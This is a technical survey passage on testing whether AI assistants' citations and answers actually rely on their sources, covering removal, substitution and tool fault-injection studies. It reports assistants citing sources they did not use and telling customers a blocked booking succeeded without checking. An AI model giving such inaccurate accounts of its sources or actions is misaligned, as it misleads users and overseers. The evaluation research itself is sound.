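ContextCite handles copies better than deleting one sentence at a time does, because some of its random subsets leave out every copy. If two sentences both give the date, half of the subsets without the first still contain the second, so the linear model gives each about half the weight that a single copy would get. With three copies, each gets about a quarter. A sentence the assistant used can therefore rank below less important ones. If the assistant can answer from memory alone, the effect is the same as having a copy in every subset, and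 every sentence gets a weight near zero.

Removal can also exaggerate a source's influence by damaging the text around it. Suppose a page reads "The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco to Marin County. It opened in 1937." Without the first sentence, "It" has no referent, and the model may fail to give the bridge's opening date even though the deleted sentence doesn't contain it. Deleting structural parts of a prompt causes the same problem. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting the question disrupts the output however good the evidence is, so this method may attribute most of the answer to the question.

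### Partial remedies and their cost

Deleting every source that states the fact solves the problem of copies, if the researcher can find them all. Yuan and colleagues automated the search. A model writes down the fact that a passage provides, the software looks for other passages that might state it, and the model checks each one. Hiding the passages found this way closed 78% of the gap between the results of hiding only the marked evidence and those of hiding every known copy.

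A simpler method covered every block of text that contained the same key words or numbers. It removed at least as many of the answers as the checked version, but it covered three times as much of the document and changed the result for 9.5% of the questions without copies, compared with 3.3%. A number such as 41% can appear in many places with different meanings, so matching on it can cover unrelated text.

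Deleting every copy of a fact shows only that the answer depends on that fact. If two pages give the same date, no combination of deletions can show which page the assistant read.

A researcher who can't tell which sources overlap can delete them in different combinations. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages how much a source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. If two pages are perfect copies, they share the credit equally. The number of combinations doubles with each added source, so researchers usually test only a sample. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses ten combinations per document as a rule of thumb, unless testing all of them takes fewer. For a question with ten pages, the approximate costs are:

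| Procedure | Extra model runs |
|---|---|
| Delete all the pages together | 1 |
| Delete each page in turn | 10 |
| ContextCite with 32 subsets | 32 |
| Delete every pair of pages | 45 |
| Estimate Shapley values by the rule of thumb | 100 |
| Test every combination | 1,023 |

These runs take less computation if the researcher has the probabilities, because the model only has to score the existing answer instead of writing a new one. ContextCite can also use the same 32 runs for every statement in the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces computation further by using a smaller model in place of the one under test, but the smaller the replacement, the less closely its results match the original's.

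Repeating runs separates the effect of removing a source from random variation, which matters most when the researcher can see only the text of the answer. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of the questions without copies, even though the inputs were identical. If an assistant answers 1937 in 18 of 20 runs with a page and 15 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be chance. Removing each of ten pages in turn and also testing the full set, with 20 runs each, takes 220 answers to a single question. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search answer, repeats its whole evaluation only three times. Even with repeated runs, a real change could come from the shorter input rather than the lost evidence, so the researcher should also test deleting irrelevant text of the same length.

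Luo and colleagues use removal to produce a new answer instead of testing the original one. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, delete every part of the question that the explanation did not credit, and ask again in a new conversation. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the method raised the correlation between how much a part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it from 0.27 to 0.87. An assistant could also delete the pages it did not cite and answer again. The uncited pages could not influence the new answer, but the assistant's memory still could.

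The easiest remedy is to ask the question once with no sources. The researcher has to drop any instruction to answer only with a source, or the assistant may decline even if it remembers the date. If it then can't give the date, memory alone was probably not enough, and the ordinary removal test becomes more informative. If it answers 1937, memory was enough, but the assistant may still have used the page, which limits how well removal can distinguish memory from use of the page. In *Cited but Unused*, deleting single passages only weakly separated remembered claims from claims based on the passages, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

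## Changing what a source says

Instead of deleting the page about the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher can change the date on it. This is the substitution test:

1. Ask when the bridge opened, and save the answer, 1937, together with the pages the assistant received.
2. Replace 1937 with a false year, such as 1940, in the text and title of every page.
3. Ask the same question again with the altered pages.
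4. Record which year comes back.

If the assistant answers 1940, it took the date from the pages, because it is unlikely to have learned that year in training. If it answers 1937, it used its memory, since no page gives that year any more. If it gives any other year, we can't tell whether it used the pages or its memory.

Deleting a page often can't show whether the answer came from the page or from the assistant's memory, because both give 1937. Changing the date on every page makes the pages disagree with memory, so the answer has to follow one or the other. It also avoids the other two problems with removal, because no second page still gives the true date, and an assistant told to answer only from sources still has sources to use. The result applies to the altered run, though, and the assistant may have treated the original pages differently.

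The input must not state or imply the true year anywhere. A question that mentions 1937 is unusable. A page that says work began in 1933 and took four years is also unusable, unless the researcher changes that sentence too.

### Germany and Taiwan

The method comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions is who the United States fought in World War I. The passage says the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany". *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review, called this kind of substitution the most popular way to test systems on conflicting knowledge.

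Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and they summarised the results in one number:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model answers 1937 in 20 of 100 altered cases, 1940 in 60 and something else in 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio ignores answers other than these two years, and such answers can be numerous. At best, the main model tested, a version of Google's T5 trained on real user questions, gave the substitute answer in little more than half of the cases. Some of its other answers were invented, and some were different words or numbers taken from the passage.

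The ratio rose with model size. On questions from the training set, it was under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was much lower on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, where the model had less memorized material to use.

The substitute also has to be believable. When the researchers replaced a number with a name, the model still gave the original number at least 83% of the time on questions like those in training. Substitutes of the same type damaged some passages too. People picked out the intended answer 82% of the time in passages with these substitutes, compared with 91% in the originals, so even a model that reads perfectly would not score 100%.

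An assistant usually receives several pages, and *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) shows how a model's answers change as more of them are altered. When a quarter of the passages were changed to give a substitute answer, the model gave the original answer to 67% of the questions in one set and the substitute to 10%. The figures were 22% and 49% with three quarters changed, and 0% and 68% with all of them changed. Because the original answers disappeared when every passage was changed, those in the first two conditions must have come from the unaltered passages, not from memory. A researcher who overlooked an unaltered passage would therefore wrongly attribute such answers to memory.

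### A name at the end of the wrong page

The best-known figure for unfaithful citations, "up to 57%", comes from a different kind of edit. Wallat and colleagues left the facts in the sources unchanged, added a few words to a page that had nothing to do with the claim, and checked whether Command-R+ would cite it.

The researchers first had the model answer questions with citations, as in the pipeline described at the start. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two pages. The researchers then appended the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to another document, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. They put that document in the input and asked again. The model again answered Carl Weathers, and cited the Nixon page along with the two original pages.

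The researchers did this with three kinds of document. They kept only the runs in which the answer contained the same words, because otherwise they could not compare the citations.

| Document that received the words | Runs | Same words came back | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
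| One the model had cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% figure is the share of planted documents that Command-R+ cited under the least favourable condition. It does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of citations.

Wallat and colleagues think a faithful citation must meet two conditions. The experiment tests one of them, that adding an irrelevant document should not affect the citations if the answer stays the same. They did not test the other, which concerns altering the cited document, because if the answer did not change, they would have to examine the model's internal computation.

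The citation of the Nixon page is good evidence that the model sometimes matches words instead of checking what a page says, but weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the name from the two original pages and then also cited a third page that contained the same words. In that case the citation would be bad, but the answer would not be post-rationalised.

In the 57% condition, a reader might take the altered document as weak support for the claim, for example if it is about the *Rocky* films and ends with the words "Carl Weathers". The researchers tested this by giving the model only the altered document. The model produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 41% when it had all the pages it had originally cited for them. Most of the altered documents were therefore probably not enough to answer the question, but the low figure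 for the genuine pages shows that the model's wording was unstable.

### Six models and an altered date

*Cited but Unused*, by Tanzeel Abbas, Tehseen Zia and David Windridge, applies the substitution test to cited answers. The researchers gave 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, to five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages. This was usually a year, which they shifted by 18 to 40 years. They found a usable number in 542 to 613 of the 800 answers, depending on the model. Between 19% and 24% of those cases were undecided, mostly because the new answer gave neither the original value nor the replacement.

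| Model | Billions of parameters | Claims decided | From memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% |

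Most answers followed the altered passages, even when this made the answers absurd. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B answered June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The citation is acceptable if the standard is whether the model relied on the passages it cited.

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with model size, but only the smallest and largest models clearly differ, and the intervals for the three largest overlap. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

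Larger models probably answer from memory more often because they have memorized more. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages. When it could give the value without them, 13.2% of its claims in the substitution test came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

The rate also depends on how far the researcher moves the date. Two of the models took the test at three distances:

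| Distance | Example for the bridge | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 1940 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 1961 | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 1787 | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If a model reads that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1787 and still answers 1937, it may be reasonably rejecting an implausible date, but the test counts the answer as coming from memory. The researchers therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest distance comes closest to showing where an answer comes from. On that view, 4.6% and 8.5% are the better estimates for these two models, and the rates in the larger table are too high.

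Their software treated a number as a year only if it fell between 1600 and 2029, and scaled any other number up or down. In one of their examples, this moved the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. The model answered 1037, and they counted that as an answer from memory. This and two similar faults affected 25 of the model's decided claims. Leaving those claims out changes its rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

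The rate also depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no sample answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four, while the number of passages made no clear difference. A rate from this test therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and choice of false value. Two laboratories that chose these differently could easily report rates for the same model that differ by a factor of two.

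### The year left in the title

The first version of the experiment had a more serious fault. It changed the passages but not their titles. For example, an altered passage about the Olympics gave the year as 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that answered 2016 could have taken the year from the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

The researchers found this by comparing the automatic labels with blind human judgements. The two disagreed on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of the 18 had this cause. Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the answers originally labelled as memory still had the true value in a title or in the question. The corrected test changes the titles and drops any case where the value is in the question.

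| Questions and model | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Short factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Short factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Questions needing explanations, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Questions needing lists, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The paper says that the fault roughly doubled the rates. That is a fair average for the first three rows, but the rate for list questions fell by a factor of nearly seven after correction. Few of the longer answers contained a usable number, so the last two corrected rates are based on only four and three remembered claims, respectively.

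Before the correction, the fault made all five rates agree closely, at between 12% and 22%, and the researchers first took this for a stable finding across datasets. Other substitution studies may have the same problem if nobody checked the headings, captions or link text.

An appendix gives three reasons why the corrected rates are so much lower than the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported, and two of them are convincing. The first is that Wallat and colleagues counted citations to a page without evidence, while the other experiment counts answers that ignore the altered evidence. The second is that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke bad citations. The appendix calls the third reason, the unedited titles, the most important, but they can't have inflated the figures of Wallat and colleagues, who only added words to pages. The titles do explain why the two studies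 seemed to agree at first.

### Reporting the false date with a warning

The test assumes that the assistant gives one year or the other, but Qwen2.5-14B often gave both. It reported the year from the passages, mentioned the one it remembered and added that the source might be wrong. When the altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year and warned that the dates "seem unusually high".

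Abbas and colleagues counted 140 such answers, or 25.7% of the model's records. Llama-3.1-8B gave five, Qwen2.5-7B gave one and the smaller models none. The count relies on a list of phrases that the researchers wrote after reading Qwen2.5-14B's answers, so it may miss warnings that other models word differently. But the difference between models doesn't depend only on this list. Among the cases the original rule left undecided, 58% of Qwen2.5-14B's contained both values, compared with 16% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

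Impossible dates explain little of why the model objected. It objected in 43 cases even when the false year was only two to five years off and never in the future.

A warning like this is probably the best response for someone who needs the right date, since it gives them the source's claim and a reason to check it. But it is hard to classify in the test, because the assistant has plainly used both the page and its memory. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages because they state the page's value. Leaving them out would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, since the 56 remembered claims would be divided by 280 instead of 420.

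Human readers tended to disagree with the test about such answers. Three annotators judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, and their majority agreed with the automatic label on 82.8% of those that had one. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the test labeled the answer "passages" and the annotators labeled it "memory". In 15 of those 18, the answer followed the passage but also included an objection to it. A researcher who runs this test on a more capable assistant should therefore plan for a third category for such answers and report it separately.

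### Finding remembered claims without a second answer

The substitution test requires generating a new answer for every claim it checks. To find a faster method, the researchers used the test's results as an answer key and scored ten existing kinds of signal against it. Each score is the probability that the signal rates a randomly chosen remembered claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so random guessing would score 0.5.

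| What the method measures | Methods | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| How the answer's probability depends on particular passages | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Whether to prefer memory or the passages when they conflict | 1 | 0.46 |

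The two best methods compare the model's predictions with and without the page at the point where the year appears. If the model already gives 1937 a probability of 0.95 without the page, the page can hardly raise it, which suggests the year came from memory. If the model had spread its probability over a dozen years and the page shifted most of it to 1937, the year more likely came from the page. A score for the whole sentence is less sensitive because most of the words in it are not the ones being tested.

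The third row contains the removal methods. Deleting a passage makes every possible year harder to justify, but it doesn't test one year against another. ContextCite scored 0.51 in a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random subsets per claim, although its designers built it to measure a passage's contribution, not to detect memory.

Even the best signal is limited because it measures what the model has learned, not what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the values without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. Among claims the model could make without the passages, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Measurements taken with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models. The method also has to be given the disputed number. When it had to search the whole answer for the most suspicious number, its score on Qwen2.5-7B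 fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The researchers should have interpreted the entailment result more cautiously. They tried four classifiers on all six models, and the 24 scores averaged 0.53. They attribute this to a known weakness of support checks, which can't detect post-rationalised citations that agree with the claim. But that can't explain the result of their most direct test, which compared each claim from Qwen2.5-7B with the altered passage it cited. None of the passages cited for the 35 remembered claims contained the claimed value, while 96.5% of those cited for the other claims did. Simply searching the passages for the claimed year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the classifier scored 0.53 and rated the remembered claims as slightly better supported. In this test, it failed because it overlooked wrong numbers, which is a weakness of the classifier and not of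 support checks in general.

### When a warning is worth showing

A developer could use the best signal to mark suspicious citations, for instance with a note that the claim may come from memory. Whether that helps depends on the signal's precision, which is the share of marked claims that came from memory.

Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed remembered claim cost *c*. If the precision is *p*, each flag on average saves *pc* and costs 1 − *p*. Flagging pays if

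*pc* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, where both errors are equally bad, precision has to exceed 0.5 for flagging to help. The highest precision among the six models was 0.45, with Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 45 of every 100 flags would be right and 55 wrong, a net loss of 10. With *c* = 3, the threshold falls to 0.25. Each correct flag then counts three times as much as a false one, so the same 100 flags give a gain of 135 and a loss of 55, a net gain of 80. At a precision of 0.45, flagging does more good than harm once a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false flag.

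A ratio above 1 seems reasonable because a false flag only sends the reader to check a sound citation, while a miss leaves a false account of where the claim came from. A ratio of 3 reduced the total penalty by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reduce it for the other three models.

Precision is low largely because remembered claims are rare. If 8 in 100 claims come from memory, a detector can rank claims quite well even though most of those it flags did not come from memory. Qwen2.5-14B did best because it had more remembered claims to find. The 0.45 may even overstate how well it did, because the paper says that one claim in five came from memory in this part of the evaluation. That matches the 20.0% found when answers with warnings are left out, not the 13.3% in the main results.

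### Rewriting the whole document

When only a date is altered, the true facts around it may remind the model of the real one. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, places, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, producing ten fictitious versions of each. Rules kept the stories coherent. Events had to stay in order, lifespans had to be realistic, and related numbers had to add up, as when an article divides 14 casualties into nine injured and five dead. The annotation took about 200 hours.

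All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over all the questions. But the models rarely failed by giving the real fact. Among wrong answers to questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the answer for the original article. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was 2.0% of 325 errors, which is six or seven answers.

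This need not contradict the rates in *Cited but Unused*, because the two tests set different tasks. A model has no memory of an invented space programme with invented astronauts, so a document about one tests whether the model can read unfamiliar material without forcing it to choose between the page and memory. Tighidet and colleagues saw the conflict return when they replaced only some of the details. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. To test reliance on a source, a researcher should therefore keep the subject recognisable and change only the fact in question and anything that would contradict its new value.

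### Edits that should change nothing

If an assistant changes its answer after an edit, the cause may be the new fact or only the change in wording. An edit that keeps the meaning the same serves as a control. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". They accepted either name as correct, but the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. In a sample of these other answers, about 40% were another form of the original name, so strict matching exaggerates the problem.

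*MemoReason* includes reasoning questions whose answers stay the same in the fictitious versions. A company with three founders, for example, still has three after they are all renamed. On these questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point rise, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse. So at least some models lose accuracy just because the names and numbers are unfamiliar.

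Harmless edits can also affect which source an assistant cites. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions with its own web searches and saved every message and search result. They chose 113 pairs of pages from these traces. Both pages in a pair came from the same search and supported the same fact, so either would have been a correct citation. A person later checked the pairs and confirmed 103 of them.

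For each pair, another model rewrote one page in two ways, once as continuous prose and once with headings, lists or tables, keeping the facts the same. The researchers then put each version in place of the original page in the saved conversation, tried the two pages in both orders, and had GPT-5.4 write only the final answer again. The four combinations per pair produced 452 answers.

The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The total number of citations did not rise, and the other page in the pair lost almost none. In one pair, both pages stated a rule that a passport must be valid for six months. GPT-5.4 did not cite the rewritten page when it was prose, but cited it three or four times when it was structured.

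The researchers had chosen in advance, as their main measure, whether GPT-5.4 cited the page at all. The citation rate rose by 4.5 points, which chance could explain. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When the researchers kept the exact wording of the prose and only laid the sentences out as a list, the effect was positive over all the pairs combined but negative in a subset that they ran twice. It is therefore unclear whether the layout, the wording or both attracted the extra citations.

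Page order mattered much less than ordinary search data suggests. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those in fifth place, but search engines put better pages first. When the researchers swapped the two pages in a pair, the higher position added 7.9 points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs it added nothing.

Selvam and Ghosh measured how many citations a page received, rather than how much the answer relied on it. A page with more citations may have had more influence on the answer, or the model may have found it easier to cite. A follow-up check by a language model favours the second explanation, because the answers expressed the facts shared by both pages about equally often in either version. If that is right, the number of citations a page receives is weak evidence of how much the assistant used it.

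They also had GPT-5.4 write 120 of the answers again from identical input. In 15% of them, it changed whether it cited the page. In *Cited but Unused*, the models always chose the most likely next token, which removes this variation, but researchers usually can't make a commercial assistant do this. Without repeated runs, a citation's disappearance after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused it.

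## Making tools return false results

The substitution test changes a fact in the documents before the assistant answers. An assistant that works in many steps gets much of its information from tools as it works, and it can call a tool again if a result looks wrong. Researchers test such assistants with fault injection, which means introducing an error into a tool call or its result during the run and watching what the assistant does next.

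A typical experiment compares two runs of the same task:

1. Run the assistant with working tools and save the trace.
2. Reset the files, bookings or databases to their starting state and run the task again.
3. When the assistant makes a chosen call, return a false result in the usual format.
4. Check whether a later action or the answer treats the false result as true.

Gurram's experiment altered the assistant's request, so the tool returned a correct result for the wrong request. In the experiments below, the request is correct but the result is wrong or misleading.

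### Faults with and without an error message

As in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, it matters whether the tool signals an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. When the computer denied permission to read a file, the models gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs and said the data was unavailable or gave no result in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data and no error message, they gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. In one such run, the assistant added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

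The assistant accurately added up what the tool returned, though the paper calls such an answer a fabrication. Some of Gurram's models, by contrast, invented results when no tool had run.

A fault may also never occur, because the assistant may not make the call that triggers it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) corrupts the first suitable result after the halfway point of a task, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%. The study excluded every run in which its fault never fired, which reduced 1,920 runs to 1,694. Kaynar and colleagues included such runs in their figures, along with 84 runs in which the partial-data fault fired but changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. Their 38.3% therefore probably understates how often the models gave a false answer after receiving incomplete data.

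### A booking change that never happened

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to change a flight. The assistant sends the change to the booking tool, the researcher's software blocks it, and the tool still returns "status: success". The assistant then tells the customer that the flight has changed. If it had looked up the booking after the success message and seen the old flight, it ignored evidence that the change might have failed. Otherwise, it relied on a message that normally means the change went through.

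He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark around this distinction, using simulated airline and retail customer service. They locate three moments in each trace:

- **The fault** arrives when the assistant receives the false result.
- **The counterevidence** arrives when the assistant has received enough information to refute that result.
- **The first use** is the first message or action after the fault that depends on the disputed fact, whether the assistant gets the fact right or wrong.

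If the assistant adopts the fault, they also record when it first treats the false result as true. Their main reference point is the first use, because it also occurs in runs where the assistant never adopts the fault. This lets them sort both groups of runs by the same rule.

They accept counterevidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concerns the same booking or item at the relevant time, and is unaffected by the fault. It must also be enough to refute the result given what the assistant can know. For example, the assistant can't use a list of a product's valid options to refute a wrong option in an order until it knows which version of the product the customer bought.

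The benchmark has four types of fault, with 30 cases each. He and colleagues admitted a case only after finding a sequence of ordinary steps that would show the assistant the counterevidence before it had to use the disputed fact. They tested two DeepSeek models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A model attempted the faulty version of a task only if it had solved the normal version. There were 1,191 faulty runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. The main results use one run per model and case:

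| Fault | What is false | What refutes it | Counterevidence before first use | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | The date of a return flight, moved earlier | The outbound flight in the same result | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | The category of a payment method | The payment's identifier in the same result | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | An option of an ordered item | The product record, once linked to that item | 25 of 58 | 47 of 58 |
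| WriteEffect | A success message for a blocked booking change | A later look at the booking | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

Every model used every false return date, even though the same tool result included the outbound flight that contradicted it. Visible evidence can be enough to expose an error and still be hard to notice.

### Seventeen out of how many?

For the blocked booking change, He and colleagues report that 101 of 141 runs adopted the fault. The counterevidence eventually appeared in 44 of those 101, but in only 17 did it appear before the first use. Their percentages for each model also reveal how many runs there were of each kind:

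| When the counterevidence appeared | Runs | Adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

The same results therefore give very different percentages, depending on the question:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the assistant treat the blocked change as done? | 101 ÷ 141 | 72% |
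| How many of the runs that adopted the fault contained counterevidence at some point? | 44 ÷ 101 | 44% |
| How many of them contained it before the first use? | 17 ÷ 101 | 17% |
| If the assistant saw the counterevidence in time, how often did it adopt the fault anyway? | 17 ÷ 57 | 30% |
| If it did not, how often did it adopt the fault? | 84 ÷ 84 | 100% |

When models had counterevidence in time, they ignored it in 30% of runs. The 72% figure overstates how often they ignored evidence, because in 84 of the 101 adopting runs they had no counterevidence when they first used the false result. The larger problem was that models often didn't look at the booking before telling the customer that it had changed.

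Even the 30% figure combines models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault in one. The smaller DeepSeek model saw it in time in 25 runs and adopted the fault in 13 or 14 of those. The larger DeepSeek model adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs but never saw the counterevidence, so its results can't show whether it would have ignored that evidence.

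The rate also depends on the software around the model. In a separate comparison of four models, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back. The number of runs in which counterevidence appeared in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which the model adopted the false success message rose from 76 to all 115. In another check, they changed the booking record to agree with the message. Adoptions rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56, so the contradictory record had been preventing some adoptions.

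A grader that reads only the end of the conversation would get nearly the opposite impression of which runs went well. Of the 27 runs in which the counterevidence came late, 26 ended with the assistant no longer claiming that the change had gone through. Of the 17 in which the assistant saw the counterevidence in time but accepted the false result anyway, 14 ended with it still making that claim. But in the 27 runs, the assistant had already treated the change as done, and withdrawing a claim does not undo anything the customer did because of it. He and colleagues recommend scoring separately whether the assistant avoided the error, whether it later withdrew it, and whether it repaired the consequences.

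### Finding these moments automatically

Three people independently labelled 120 faulty traces and almost always agreed on whether the assistant had adopted the fault. He and colleagues then tested several automatic methods against the final human labels. The adoption score below is F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the adoptions and most of what it flags is correct. The last column shows how often each method found the exact step where the assistant first relied on the false result.

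| Method | Adoption score (0 to 1) | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with the trace | 0.64 | 34% |
| The same judge, also told which fact was in dispute and what would refute it | 0.82 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed traces, adapted to the task | 0.82 | 51% |
| Rules learned from normal database records | 0.77 | 0% |
| Check of the format of tool results | 0.00 | 0% |

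The format check found nothing because the false results had the right format. The learned rules often raised an alarm close to the right step, but they detect abnormal data rather than the moment when the assistant relies on it.

The judge with the extra information also mistook faulty runs for runs where the assistant had adopted the fault. Among faulty runs where the assistant had not adopted the false value, it wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 it gave a verdict on, compared with 5 of 32 normal runs. AgentRx detected 93% of the adoptions that followed timely counterevidence but only 9% of those in traces with no counterevidence. Adoptions without counterevidence were the most common kind for the blocked booking change. A company that relied on this method could therefore miss most cases where its assistant never checked the tool's result.

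### When the check is also wrong

Looking up the booking exposes the false message only because the lookup works. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests what happens when the check can be wrong too. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, an assistant analyses small tables of sales, campaign or clinic data. In one task, Store B has the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered result gives that amount for Store A. The table remains correct, so the assistant can find the right answer by reading the rows.

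An OpenAI model attempted 118 tasks in three agent frameworks, with and without the false results. The last column shows the share of runs with a false result in which the assistant repeated that result in its answer without checking it or pointing out a problem.

| Framework | Correct with true results | Correct with false results | Runs that received a false result | Repeated it unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
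| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 27% |

False results lowered accuracy by 26 to 39 percentage points. The effect of receiving a false result is probably larger, because the accuracy figures include runs that never received one.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph, starting the task again worked better than telling the assistant to check its first answer. A single attempt was correct on 89% of the tasks with false results. A second attempt was correct on 90% when it received the first answer and an instruction to verify it, on 97% when a checklist was added, and on 100% when it started again with no instruction to check anything.

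This happened at least partly because the software falsified only one result per task, so a fresh attempt could get correct data by asking again. The scoring program may also have exaggerated the difference. On a sample of 20 tasks, it marked 80% of the verified answers correct, while human annotators marked all of the verified answers and all of the fresh attempts correct.

In a more controlled experiment, the assistant first gave a false answer based on a false tool result. It then either reviewed that answer or started again, with a new tool result either way. The answer was correct in 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 fresh attempts when the new result was true, and in none when it was false. The underlying rows were still correct, but the assistant did not successfully query them in any of the 48 reviews with a second false result. Calling the same tool again is therefore a poor check if the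 tool repeats its error.

Tao and Yin also varied the probability that a false result would recur. Across 1,572 runs, the assistant checked the result and still adopted a false value in 101. In 78 of these, every relevant check also returned false data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the researchers could automatically match only one of them to the correct answer. A log entry showing that the assistant checked its work is therefore weak evidence that it saw the correct answer and rejected it.

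The controlled experiment also shows how easily a test can exaggerate an assistant's resistance to false results. Each tool result gave the same number in three formats. The assistant answered 20 of 24 questions correctly when the researchers changed only one format, and none when they changed all three. *Cited but Unused* had a similar problem because it left the year in the page titles.

### Compared with no evidence at all

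An assistant that loses accuracy when given false results may still do better than it would without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison by having tool calls return true evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The assistant had the same instructions, tools and step limit in every condition. HotpotQA scores measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one, and the other scores are the percentage of correct answers.

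| Task and model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
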